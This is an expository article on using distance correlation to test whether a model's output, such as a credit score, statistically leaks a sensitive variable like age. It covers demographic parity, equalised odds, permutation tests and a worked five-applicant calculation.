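# Distance correlation as a test of whether a model's output leaks a sensitive variable

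## What does it mean for a model's output to leak a sensitive variable?

Distance correlation measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. For variables with finite means, it equals 0 only when the two are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2007) introduced the measure, which has since been used to audit machine-learning models. An auditor computes the distance correlation between a model's outputs and a variable that the outputs should not reveal, such as a person's age or the hospital that made a scan.

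Consumer lending shows why a model's output needs checking for leaks. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a model that uses debts, late payments and length of credit history, but not age. The scores will very likely vary with age anyway, because nobody aged 24 has a 20-year credit history. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found that, in a national sample of 301,536 credit records, people under 30 had lower scores on average than older people, and some inputs describing the age of a credit record were highly correlated with the person's age.

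### Scores, sensitive variables and proxies

A model's output is whatever it returns for a case. Often this is a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, which a threshold then turns into a decision, such as whether to approve a loan. A sensitive variable is one that the output should not depend on. Some sensitive variables are protected attributes, which are personal characteristics such as sex, ethnicity or age. Others are nuisance variables, which are technical or background factors. In an example from *XAudit* (2022), the nuisance variable is pen markings on X-rays, which an auditor suspects a lung-cancer model's predictions track.

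A leak is any statistical dependence between the output and the sensitive variable. This definition is deliberately broad and does not settle whether a given leak is unfair or unlawful. US antidiscrimination law recognises two theories of harm: disparate treatment, where a lender uses a protected attribute to make decisions, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking process produces unequal outcomes across groups (Sharma, *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, 2026). Disparate-impact claims in lending are now in doubt because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, effective July 21, 2026, based on the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise them (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026).

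A model's output can leak a sensitive variable that is not among its inputs, because a neutral-looking input can carry information about that variable and stand in for it. Such an input is called a proxy, and credit-history length is one for age. Inputs that are weak proxies individually can be a strong proxy together. In an example from the textbook chapter *Classification*, a visit to one website may correlate only slightly with being female, but many such visits together can predict gender well. If the sensitive variable helps to predict the outcome and a developer deletes it, training will tend to find a substitute in the remaining inputs. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues that when the outcome itself varies with the protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that association, whatever inputs it uses.

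Deleting the proxies as well can remove useful information. The Federal Reserve found that credit-history length predicted repayment even in models its staff fitted to people in a single age group, so a lender that dropped it would lose information about risk as well as age.

### Independence, with and without the true label

Write Ŷ for the model's output, A for the sensitive variable and Y for the true label, which is the outcome the model tries to predict (here, whether the applicant repays). The output is independent of A when it has the same distribution at every value of A:

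P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t) for every t and every a.

Independence between a model's output Ŷ and a sensitive variable A is written Ŷ ⊥ A. When A is a protected attribute, this condition is called demographic parity. For yes-or-no decisions, it means equal approval rates across groups. For scores, it requires the same distribution in every group. Lee, Antonio and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) that groups can have identical average predictions but different distributions. Suppose every applicant under 30 scores 600, while half of the older applicants score 500 and half score 700. Both groups average 600, but a threshold of 650 approves half of the older group and nobody under 30.

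If a score is independent of A, so is any decision made by applying one common threshold to it. The reverse does not hold. In the same example, a threshold of 450 approves everybody, so the decisions satisfy demographic parity even though the scores leak age. This is a good reason to audit the scores when the lender will supply them.

Conditional independence asks for the same thing separately among people with the same true label:

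P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y) for every t, a and y,

or Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. This is equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative to demographic parity. They had two complaints about demographic parity. It permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, so long as the percentages agree. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups really do repay at different rates. Equalised odds always allows the perfect predictor, but it leans heavily on the true label, and *Classification* warns that labels can themselves reflect existing injustice.

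One of the two conditions can hold without the other. In an invented example, 50 of 100 younger applicants and 80 of 100 older applicants would repay.

| Applicants | Number | Model 1 approves | Model 2 approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, would repay | 50 | 40 (80%) | 45 (90%) |
| Under 30, would default | 50 | 10 (20%) | 15 (30%) |
| 30 and over, would repay | 80 | 64 (80%) | 56 (70%) |
| 30 and over, would default | 20 | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
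| All under 30 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 60 (60%) |
| All 30 and over | 100 | 68 (68%) | 60 (60%) |

Model 1 satisfies equalised odds because it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both age groups. It breaks demographic parity because it approves 50% of young applicants and 68% of older ones. Model 2 satisfies demographic parity by approving 60% of each group, but it breaks equalised odds because it approves 90% of young repayers and only 70% of older ones.

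A better model would not avoid this conflict. Suppose a model approves a share r₁ of repayers and r₀ of defaulters in every group, as equalised odds requires. If a share p of a group repays, the group's approval rate is r₀ + p(r₁ − r₀). For Model 1 that is 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives 50% at p = 0.5 and 68% at p = 0.8. The groups' approval rates can be equal only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if r₁ = r₀, in which case the model's decisions don't distinguish repayers from defaulters. *Classification* proves the general version for any outcome with two values. With three or more possible outcomes, the conflict is not inevitable.

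Model 1 therefore leaks age, even though it satisfies equalised odds. Its owner might reply that the leak is entirely due to differences in repayment, and an auditor can check this with a conditional test.

### Dependence, recovery and cause

An auditor who worries that a model's output leaks age could be asking whether the output depends on age, whether someone could recover age from the output, or whether age caused the output.

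*Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) formulates auditing as determining whether, and how strongly, a model's output and a protected variable are statistically dependent. The paper notes that a predictor can be biased by a protected variable it doesn't take as input, because its inputs depend on that variable. The paper's formulation treats leaking a variable and relying on it as the same, but it is safer for an audit to distinguish the two.

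Recovery concerns how accurately someone could guess the sensitive variable from the model's output. With Model 1, the best guess is that approved applicants are 30 or over and refused applicants are under 30. This is right for 118 of the 200 applicants, or 59%, compared with 50% from tossing a coin. A model's output can therefore leak age while revealing little about any one person. Diaz and colleagues study auditors who train a second model to guess the sensitive variable. Success proves a leak, but the second model may fail only because it is too weak.

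A relation between a model's output and a sensitive variable also doesn't show what caused it, as a Federal Reserve study illustrates. Its staff re-estimated their scoring model on people of a single age group, so that no input could gain weight by acting as a proxy for age. Scores for younger people fell, and scores for older people rose. The proxy effect in the ordinary model had therefore slightly helped the young, although their scores were still lower overall. Someone who looked only at the relation between score and age would have guessed the opposite.

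An auditor can test for causes by experiment. *XAudit* calls a feature sensitive if changing its value in the input changes the prediction, so they could erase the pen markings from an X-ray and run the model again. But this only tests the effect of inputs. The lender's model passes because it has no age field to change, yet its scores still vary with age. Conversely, a lender could set a separate threshold for each age group so that approval rates match. Every decision would then use age, but the decisions would be statistically independent of it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) draws a related distinction between zip code being a proxy for race and a credit model *using* zip code as a proxy for race. The use of a proxy is the more causal notion, and a finding of discrimination generally requires it.

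Hardt and colleagues prove that no amount of data on outputs, labels and attributes can settle the causal question in general. They construct two worlds that such data cannot distinguish. In one, the best score looks like profiling because it adds a stand-in for the protected attribute, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home, to a record of financial behaviour that is related to the attribute only through repayment. In the other, the attribute affects wealth, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, and the best score is wealth itself.

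The construction codes both the attribute A and repayment Y as +1 or −1. In the profiling world, the odds of repayment are e²ᴬ and the behaviour record is Y plus standard normal noise, so the score is A + Y + noise. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment at a score of r are e²ʳ, regardless of A. For the wealth world, Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same distribution within each group as the profiling score, and set the odds of repayment at wealth r to e²ʳ. Score, attribute and label therefore have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so any statistic computed from those three columns, including distance correlation, is also the same.

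Distance correlation measures the statistical dependence between a model's output and the sensitive variable. It does not measure how accurately someone could guess the variable from the output, and it cannot identify what caused the output.

### Pearson correlation and the permutation test

Pearson correlation is the familiar measure of association. It is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations: ρ = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y). It ranges from −1 to 1 and reaches either extreme only when the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line. Independent variables with finite variances have a Pearson correlation of 0, but dependent variables can too. For example, if scores rose up to age 50 and fell at the same rate afterwards, in a population spread symmetrically around 50, the correlation between age and score would be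 0 even though scores depend on age. *An Interpretable Measure for Quantifying Predictive Dependence between Continuous Random Variables* (2025) describes Pearson correlation as good at measuring linear association but poor at measuring non-linear association. Lee and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier fairness methods that reduce Pearson correlation during training, since a model can reach a correlation of 0 and still leak the sensitive variable.

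Whatever measure an auditor uses, its observed value could be an accident of the sample, and a permutation test checks for this. The auditor computes the measure on the real data, shuffles the ages among the applicants while leaving the scores in place, and computes it again. Shuffling destroys any relation between score and age but keeps both sets of values intact, so many shuffles show what the measure looks like when nothing leaks. If b out of w shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the usual p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1), for which *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) supplies proofs. With 999 shuffles, 4 of which match or exceed the real value, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many software packages leave out the added 1s and can report a p-value of exactly zero, which makes no inferential sense.

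DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, favor permutation tests for audits because these tests treat the model as a black box and work with any metric. They also show how people misuse them. Shuffling simulates groups with identical distributions, so a test meant only to compare two averages can reject too often when the groups differ in spread. An audit for leaks doesn't have this problem, because independence means the groups have identical output distributions.

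### What data an audit needs

To test for demographic parity, an auditor needs the model's output and the sensitive variable for each case. Testing for equalised odds also requires the true label. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because they do not use the model's inputs or its internal workings. The auditor does not need the model's weights, its training data or the ability to run it. For proprietary credit scores, this may be the only kind of audit an outsider can do.

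The sensitive variable is often hard to obtain. Federal law generally prohibits US lenders from collecting race, sex and similar data on applications for credit other than mortgages, and the Federal Reserve had to match credit records to Social Security files for its study. Lenders more often impute protected attributes, for instance by estimating the probability of each ethnicity from surname and address. Sharma shows that imputing with a calibrated estimator moves a group's apparent share of any set of applicants closer to its share of the whole population, so a strong association looks weaker than it is. Nuisance variables tend to be easier to obtain. For example, a hospital usually knows which scanner produced an image.

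Demographic parity depends on the population as well as the model, so the choice of cases also matters. If both age groups in the applicant pool repaid at the same rate, Model 1's approval rates would become equal without any change to the model.

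## What does distance correlation measure?

Distance correlation compares records in pairs. If a model's scores are independent of age, the gap between two applicants' ages does not help predict the gap between their scores. If the scores depend on age, pairs that are far apart in age tend to have scores that are unusually far apart or unusually close.

Distance correlation compares how far apart pairs of people are in one variable with how far apart they are in another, and combines these comparisons into one number. For example, five loan applicants might be aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The youngest and oldest are furthest apart in age but have the same score. The applicants aged 20 and 40 are half as far apart in age, but their scores differ by 0.4, the largest gap in the group.

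### The calculation

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the values of the sensitive variable for n records, and y₁, …, yₙ the model's outputs for the same records. (X and Y are simply the two variables under comparison, so Y here is the output and not the true label.) *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* sets out a calculation with four steps:

1. Find the distance between every two records on each variable: a_jk = |x_j − x_k| and b_jk = |y_j − y_k|.
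2. Centre the distances. From a_jk, subtract record j's average distance and record k's average distance, then add back the average over all pairs: c_jk = a_jk − ā_j − ā_k + ā. The same operation on b_jk gives d_jk.
3. Multiply matching entries and average all n² products. The result is the squared distance covariance: V²(X, Y) = (1/n²) Σ c_jk d_jk.
4. Normalise: R² = V²(X, Y) / √(V²(X, X) · V²(Y, Y)). The distance correlation R is the square root of this.

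The second step, double centring, adjusts for some records being far from most others. A 20-year-old in this group is far in age from most of the others, while a 40-year-old isn't very far from anyone. The sum ā_j + ā_k − ā predicts the distance between two records from each one's average distance to the group. The centred distance is the actual distance minus that prediction. The centring is called "double" because centred distances average zero along every row and every column of the table of pairs.

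The third step resembles ordinary covariance, which also averages products of deviations. But distance covariance averages n² products, one for each pair of records, as Székely and Rizzo (2009) point out in *Rejoinder*.

The fourth step removes the units. V²(X, Y) is in units of age times score, so its size alone means little. The third step gives V²(X, X), the distance variance of X, when both variables are X. It is zero only if every record has the same value of X, and in that case R is 0 by convention. A model that gives everyone the same score therefore has a distance correlation of 0 with every sensitive variable, which is correct because a constant score leaks nothing.

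### A worked example

Shifting, rescaling or reflecting either variable leaves R unchanged, so the five applicants' ages and scores can be coded as simpler numbers. Subtracting 40 from each age and dividing by 10 gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting each score from 0.6 and multiplying by 10 gives 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which are the squares of the coded ages.

Each cell below contains the distance between two applicants in coded age, then their distance in coded score.

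| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| 30 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| 40 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 1.2, 2.0 |
| 50 | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| 60 | 4, 0 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 2.0, 2.0 |

The average over all 25 cells is 1.6 for age and 1.76 for score. For the applicants aged 20 and 60, the predicted age distance is 2.0 + 2.0 − 1.6 = 2.4. The actual distance is 4, so the centred distance is 1.6. Their predicted score distance is 2.0 + 2.0 − 1.76 = 2.24 and the actual one is 0, so the centred distance is −2.24. The same arithmetic for every pair gives these centred distances for age:

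| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 30 | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −2.4 |

and these for score:

| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.24 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.36 | −2.24 |
| 30 | 1.36 | −1.04 | −0.64 | −1.04 | 1.36 |
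| 40 | 1.76 | −0.64 | −2.24 | −0.64 | 1.76 |
| 50 | 1.36 | −1.04 | −0.64 | −1.04 | 1.36 |
| 60 | −2.24 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.36 | −2.24 |

Multiplying matching cells and adding the 25 products gives 11.2, so V²(X, Y) = 11.2/25 = 0.448. Squaring the entries of each table and averaging gives distance variances of 1.216 for age and 2.330 for score. Therefore

R² = 0.448 / √(1.216 × 2.330) = 0.266, and R = 0.516.

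The Pearson correlation of the same data is 0.

Some of the products are negative. The 20–60 pair contributes −3.584 in each of its two cells, because those applicants are further apart in age than predicted but closer in score than predicted. If scores rose steadily with age, the same pair would contribute a positive amount, and R would be 1.

The total is positive because the five products on the diagonal add up to 15.04, while the other twenty add up to −3.84. If the five applicants stand for a whole population in which the five ages are equally common, a diagonal cell represents two people of the same age. They also have the same score, which is good evidence that score depends on age. The formula then gives the exact population value, so R is 0.516 for that population too. In a small sample, though, each diagonal cell compares a record with itself, so the two always match, whether or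 not the model leaks anything. This makes the sample value too high on average when there is no leak.

### Why centre the distances?

Without the centring, the ordinary covariance between the raw age distances and the raw score distances would be zero for independent variables, but also for some dependent ones. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Distance Covariance, Independence, and Pairwise Differences*, construct an example with four equally likely points: (−1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0.6) and (0, −1). The second variable depends on the first, since it is always 1 when the first is −1 or 1, and never 1 when the first is 0. But the average product of the raw distances is 0.6, which equals the product of the two average distances, 0.75 and 0.8, so the covariance of the raw distances is zero.

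With double centring, V² is 0.1 and R is 0.51. Centring helps because it uses the positions of the points as well as the gaps between them. The raw distance from each of the four points to itself is zero on both variables, but the centred values differ because some points are further than others from the rest of the group.

### The population definition

The sample calculation estimates a property of the population, which *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* defines through characteristic functions. The characteristic function of X is

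φ_X(s) = E[e^(isX)] = E[cos(sX)] + i·E[sin(sX)],

where E means the population average and i is the square root of −1. For each frequency s, it records the average height of a cosine wave and of a sine wave at the values that X takes. A low frequency gives a slow wave that changes little between neighbouring values, and a high frequency gives a fast one. The averages at all frequencies together determine the distribution of X completely.

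Two variables also have a joint characteristic function, φ_XY(s, t) = E[e^(isX + itY)]. X and Y are independent exactly when φ_XY(s, t) = φ_X(s)·φ_Y(t) for every s and t. Distance covariance measures the total departure from this equality:

V²(X, Y) = (1/π²) ∫∫ |φ_XY(s, t) − φ_X(s)φ_Y(t)|² / (s²t²) ds dt.

The difference inside the bars is the covariance between a wave in X and a wave in Y. For age and score, V² is therefore a weighted sum of the squared covariances between each wave in age and each wave in score, with weight 1/(π²s²t²). A straight-line trend is only one of the patterns that can make some of these covariances nonzero.

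*A Basic Treatment of the Distance Covariance* (Edelmann, Terzer and Richards, 2022) gives a short proof that V² is zero only if X and Y are independent. If X and Y are dependent, the two sides of the equality differ for at least one pair of frequencies. Characteristic functions are continuous, so the two sides also differ throughout a small region around that pair. The weight is positive everywhere, so this region adds a positive amount to the integral. No other region can cancel that amount, because the integrand is a square and therefore never negative.

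The four-step calculation gives exactly the same result as this integral with sample averages in place of population averages. This is why the sample V² can't be negative, even though many of its products can be. As the sample grows, the sample value converges to the population value.

### The weight function

The proof works for any weight that is positive everywhere, so there must be another reason for choosing 1/(s²t²). This weight is not integrable, meaning the area under it is infinite, because it grows without limit as either frequency approaches zero. An integrable weight, such as a bell curve, seems safer because it would keep the integral finite even for variables whose means are infinite.

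An integrable weight makes the coefficient depend on the variables' units. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* proves that if both variables have finite variance and are scaled towards zero together, the squared coefficient approaches the square of the Pearson correlation. This happens because an integrable weight puts nearly all of its total on a limited range of frequencies. When the data occupy a narrow enough range, waves at those frequencies are nearly straight lines over it, and the covariance between two linear functions of the variables is a multiple of the ordinary covariance. Two dependent variables with a Pearson correlation of 0 can therefore get a coefficient arbitrarily close to 0 if both are measured in large enough units.

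The five applicants show how large the effect can be. Böttcher, Keller-Ressel and Schilling (2017), in *Detecting independence of random vectors*, generalise distance covariance to other weights, and show that each weight corresponds to a different way of measuring distance. A bell-shaped weight corresponds to replacing each distance z with 1 − e^(−z²/2). Repeating the worked example with that replacement gives these results:

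| Values | R with bell-shaped weight | R with weight 1/(π²s²t²) |
|---|---|---|
| Coded ages and scores | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| The same, divided by 10 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| The same, divided by 100 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

The score depends on age in the same way in every row. With the bell-shaped weight, the result would still be exactly 0 only if the score and age were independent, but an auditor who saw 0.01 would probably conclude that there was almost no leak.

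The weight 1/(s²t²) avoids this because it has the same shape at every scale. Multiplying both variables by ε multiplies both V²(X, Y) and the denominator of R² by ε², so R² stays the same. Böttcher and colleagues prove that this is the only possible weight, apart from a constant multiplier, if V² must grow in proportion to the units of each variable and stay the same under rotations.

### The same quantity in expected distances

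The weight also leads back to plain distances, through the identity

∫ (1 − cos(sz))/s² ds = π|z|.

Expanding the square in the definition of V² produces averages of cosines of differences, such as cos(s(X − X′)), where X and X′ are the ages of two people drawn at random. The identity turns each of these into an ordinary distance. To write down what remains, draw three people independently from the population, with values (X, Y), (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″). Let g = |X − X′| be the age gap between the first two people, h = |Y − Y′| their score gap, and h* = |Y − Y″| the score gap between the first person and the third. Then

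V²(X, Y) = E[g·h] + E[g]·E[h] − 2E[g·h*].

The first term is the average, over pairs of people, of their age gap times their score gap. The second is the average age gap times the average score gap. The third is the average, over groups of three people, of the age gap between the first and second times the score gap between the first and third. In the five-age population, these values are 3.36, 2.816 and 2.864, so V² = 3.36 + 2.816 − 2 × 2.864 = 0.448, as before.

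This form also shows what double centring adds to the covariance of the raw distances. That covariance is the first term minus the second. The rest of V² is a correction, −2Cov(|X − X′|, |Y − Y″|), which accounts for people who are far from others on both variables. In Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's four-point example, the raw covariance is zero and the covariance in the correction is −0.05, so V² = 0.1.

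The two definitions need slightly different assumptions. The 2007 derivation of the expected-distance formula assumes that both variables have finite variances, although V² is finite whenever both have finite means. Edelmann and colleagues show that V² is then at most 4·E|X|·E|Y|. Janson's *On distance covariance in metric and Hilbert spaces* (2019) compares four definitions of distance covariance and looks for the weakest such assumptions under which each one works. These assumptions rarely matter to an auditor, because ages and estimated probabilities are bounded and so have finite means and variances.

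### What values of 0, 1 and in between mean

An R of 0 means independence. R is never negative, so it can't show whether scores rise or fall with age.

*Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* proves that the sample distance correlation is exactly 1 only if one set of points is a copy of the other, apart from shifting, uniform rescaling, rotation and reflection. When each variable is a single number, this means all the points lie on a sloping straight line. The five applicants' scores are an exact function of their ages, but R is only 0.516 because the relation is curved.

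A value *near* 1 can also come from a single record. Leyder, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Is Distance Correlation Robust?*, replace one record in a sample with a point that is extreme on both variables. As that point moves further out, its distances to the other points become much larger than the distances among them, and the sample distance correlation approaches 1 even if the two variables are independent. Fixed limits on both variables prevent this. The risk is greater with an unbounded variable such as income, where a data-entry error can be enormous.

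One special case helps in interpreting values of R between 0 and 1. If X and Y follow a bivariate normal distribution (an elliptical cloud of points), R depends only on the Pearson correlation ρ and always lies between 0.89|ρ| and |ρ|. For example, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to R = 0.45.

The other case is two yes-or-no variables, for which R equals |ρ| exactly. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw show that V² is then the sum of four squared differences, one for each combination of answers. Each difference is the actual share of records with that combination minus the share expected under independence. In the invented lending example, Model 1 approved 50 of 100 applicants under 30 and 68 of 100 older ones. Approved applicants under 30 make up 25% of the total, compared with 50% × 59% = 29.5% expected under independence. All four combinations differ from their expected shares by 4.5 percentage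 points, so V² = 4 × 0.045² = 0.0081. Normalising gives R = 0.18.

### Several variables at once

Either variable can consist of several numbers, and the two need not have the same number of dimensions. For example, an auditor might compare the ten probabilities an image classifier returns for each image with the patient's age. For the probabilities, the auditor replaces the absolute difference between two records with the straight-line distance between two points in ten dimensions. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

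Units matter when one variable combines several quantities. Rotating the coordinates or multiplying them all by the same number leaves R unchanged, but rescaling only one of them changes it. If a sensitive variable combines age in years with income in dollars, nearly all of the distance between two people will come from income, so a leak of age could have little effect on R. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* offers a version that first standardises the data using their sample covariances, so that the choice of units no longer matters.

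Nonlinear transformations can change R even when each variable is a single number. For example, a lender could report a probability of repayment or the corresponding odds. Both contain the same information, so if one is independent of age, the other is too. But their distance correlations with age will generally differ, because converting probabilities to odds stretches some gaps more than others. An auditor comparing two models should therefore put their outputs on the same scale first. Replacing every value with its rank removes the problem for single-number variables, but Székely and Rizzo (2009) warn in *Brownian Distance Covariance* that the resulting test usually has less power to detect dependence.

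### Pearson correlation and Brownian motion as relatives

Distance correlation belongs to a family of measures that raise each distance to a power before centring. Any power strictly between 0 and 2 gives a coefficient that is zero only when the variables are independent, provided the relevant averages are finite. At a power of 2, the coefficient can be zero even when the variables are dependent, and for single-number variables it equals the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. Squaring the distances between the five applicants would therefore reduce the result from 0.516 to 0.

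Székely and Rizzo found another link between distance covariance and ordinary covariance, through Brownian motion, the mathematical model of a randomly wandering path. Each age is replaced by the height of one random path at that point, and each score by the height of a second, independent path. The ordinary covariance between the transformed ages and scores varies with the pair of paths. Its square, averaged over all possible pairs, is the squared Brownian covariance.

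For variables with finite variances, this average equals V² if the paths have twice the variance of standard Brownian motion. Replacing both random paths with the identity function, which leaves the variables unchanged, gives the square of the ordinary covariance. Distance covariance can therefore be understood as ordinary covariance after many random distortions of the two scales. These distortions can turn a relationship that rises and then falls into one that ordinary covariance detects.

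### R or R²?

Papers use "distance correlation" and "dCor" for two different numbers, R and R². The original definition takes the square root and gives R. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw omit the square root and report R² as "dCor", though they note that the usual definition is the square root of theirs. Leyder and colleagues do the same. Similarly, some papers use "distance covariance" and "distance variance" for V, and others use them for V².

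R² is much smaller than R when dependence is weak. An R of 0.1 is an R² of 0.01, and an R of 0.3 is an R² of 0.09. For a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1 and its square, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw give a "dCor" of about 0.24. This is R², so R is about 0.49, close to the 0.516 in the five-age example. A reader who took 0.24 for R would think the dependence much weaker than in that example.

Software can also return either R or R². In the *energy* package for the statistical language R, the function *dcor* returns R, but Raymaekers and Rousseeuw use its function *dcor2d* to get R². When they use *dcor* from the *dccpp* package, they have to square the result. A permutation test gives the same p-value either way, because squaring non-negative numbers doesn't change their order. But anyone who compares two published values, or sets a maximum acceptable value for an audit, needs to know whether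 each source reports R or R².

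## What does it find that Pearson correlation misses?

Pearson correlation can be 0 even when a model's scores depend on the sensitive variable, because it adds up positive and negative contributions that can cancel. In the five-age example, scores rise from 0.2 at age 20 to 0.6 at age 40 and fall back to 0.2 at age 60. The average age is 40 and the average score is 0.4. Multiplying each person's deviation from the average age by their deviation from the average score gives 4, −1, 0, 1 and −4, which add up to 0. Yet with a threshold of 0.4, the model approves the applicants aged 30, 40 and 50 and refuses those aged 20 and 60.

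The contributions to distance correlation cannot cancel out in this way, and R is 0.516 for the same data.

### Relationships that change direction

An auditor who suspected this pattern could still find it with Pearson correlation, by correlating the scores with the squared difference between each applicant's age and 40. The result is −1, the strongest possible negative correlation. But the auditor would have to guess both the shape of the relationship and the age at which it changes direction, which distance correlation doesn't require.

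Simulations show the same contrast for other shapes. Newton (2009), in *Introducing the Discussion Paper by Székely and Rizzo*, drew 500 points from each of six unusual joint distributions, all with a true Pearson correlation of 0. The variables were dependent in five of them. The sample Pearson correlation was close to 0 in all six, but tests based on distance correlation gave small p-values only for the five dependent cases. *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (2014) compares the two coefficients on nine shapes, with samples of up to 10,000 points. In six of the nine, Pearson correlation goes to 0 as the sample grows, but distance correlation does not.

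Simulations in which distance correlation detects a dependence that Pearson correlation misses use relationships chosen to make Pearson correlation fail, so the results don't show how often real models have leaks of this kind. If a credit score mostly rose with age, for example, its Pearson correlation with age would be clearly positive, and either coefficient would reveal the leak.

### Groups with the same average score

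When a protected attribute has only two values, its relationship with the model's output can't rise and then fall, but Pearson correlation can still miss a leak, as in the earlier example of two age groups whose credit scores both averaged 600. In a version of that example with scores between 0 and 1 and groups of equal size, everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.3 and half scores 0.7. The averages are equal, so the Pearson correlation between group and score is 0, but the distance correlation is R = 0.67.

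The difference matters as soon as the lender picks a threshold:

| Threshold | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.5 | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| Between 0.5 and 0.7 | 0% | 50% | −50 points |
| Above 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Which group does better depends entirely on the threshold, and the average scores give no hint of either gap.

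Something similar can happen with a continuous sensitive variable. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw give the example of a bivariate t-distribution, which looks like a round normal cloud of points but has heavier tails. The average of Y is 0 at every value of X, so the Pearson correlation is 0, but the spread of Y grows as X moves away from the centre. With five degrees of freedom (a setting that controls how heavy the tails are), the variance of Y is 1.25 where X = 0 and 3.5 where X = 3. The distance correlation is positive. It shrinks towards 0 as the degrees of freedom increase and the distribution approaches a normal one, in which X and Y are independent.

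A model could produce this pattern if it had much less information about some people than others. Scores for applicants with little credit history might bunch near the average, while scores for applicants with long histories spread out in both directions.

### Gaps in approval rates at every threshold

For an attribute with two values, distance covariance has an exact interpretation in terms of approval rates. Let p be the share of applicants in group A, and let the attribute X be 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The distance between two people on X is then 1 if they belong to different groups and 0 otherwise. Let D_AB be the average distance between the scores of a random member of A and a random member of B. Let D_AA and D_BB be the average distances between the scores of two random members of A and two random members of B, respectively.

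The expected-distance formula for V² has three terms, which become:

- E[|X − X′|·|Y − Y′|] = 2p(1−p)·D_AB, because the product is zero unless the two people belong to different groups.
- E|X − X′|·E|Y − Y′| = 2p(1−p)·[p²D_AA + (1−p)²D_BB + 2p(1−p)D_AB], where the square brackets contain the average score distance between any two applicants.
- E[|X − X′|·|Y − Y″|] = p(1−p)·[pD_AA + (1−p)D_BB + D_AB], because the first two people must belong to different groups while the third can belong to either.

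Adding the first two terms and subtracting twice the third leaves

V² = 2p²(1−p)² · (2D_AB − D_AA − D_BB).

The quantity in the last brackets is the energy distance between the two groups' scores. It compares distances between groups with distances within them, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Some texts use the name "energy distance" only for the square root of this quantity. Panda, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing*, prove the same relation between distance covariance and energy distance for samples.

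The next step turns energy distance into approval rates. The distance between two scores is the length of the range of thresholds that would approve one person and refuse the other. For example, every threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 separates a score of 0.3 from a score of 0.5, and that range is 0.2 long. Let a(t) and b(t) be the shares of groups A and B that score above a threshold t. A random member of A and a random member of B get different decisions with probability a(1−b) + b(1−a). Two random members of A get different decisions with probability 2a(1−a), and two random members of B with probability 2b(1−b). Adding these probabilities up over all thresholds gives the average distances, so the energy distance is

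2D_AB − D_AA − D_BB = ∫ [2a(1−b) + 2b(1−a) − 2a(1−a) − 2b(1−b)] dt = 2 ∫ [a(t) − b(t)]² dt.

*Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) proves this identity by the same route. Substituting it into the formula for V² gives

V² = 4p²(1−p)² ∫ [a(t) − b(t)]² dt.

The difference a(t) − b(t) is the demographic-parity gap if the lender uses threshold t. V² therefore summarizes the gaps at every threshold the lender could choose. It is zero only if there is no gap at any threshold, since a gap at one threshold always extends over at least a short range of neighbouring thresholds.

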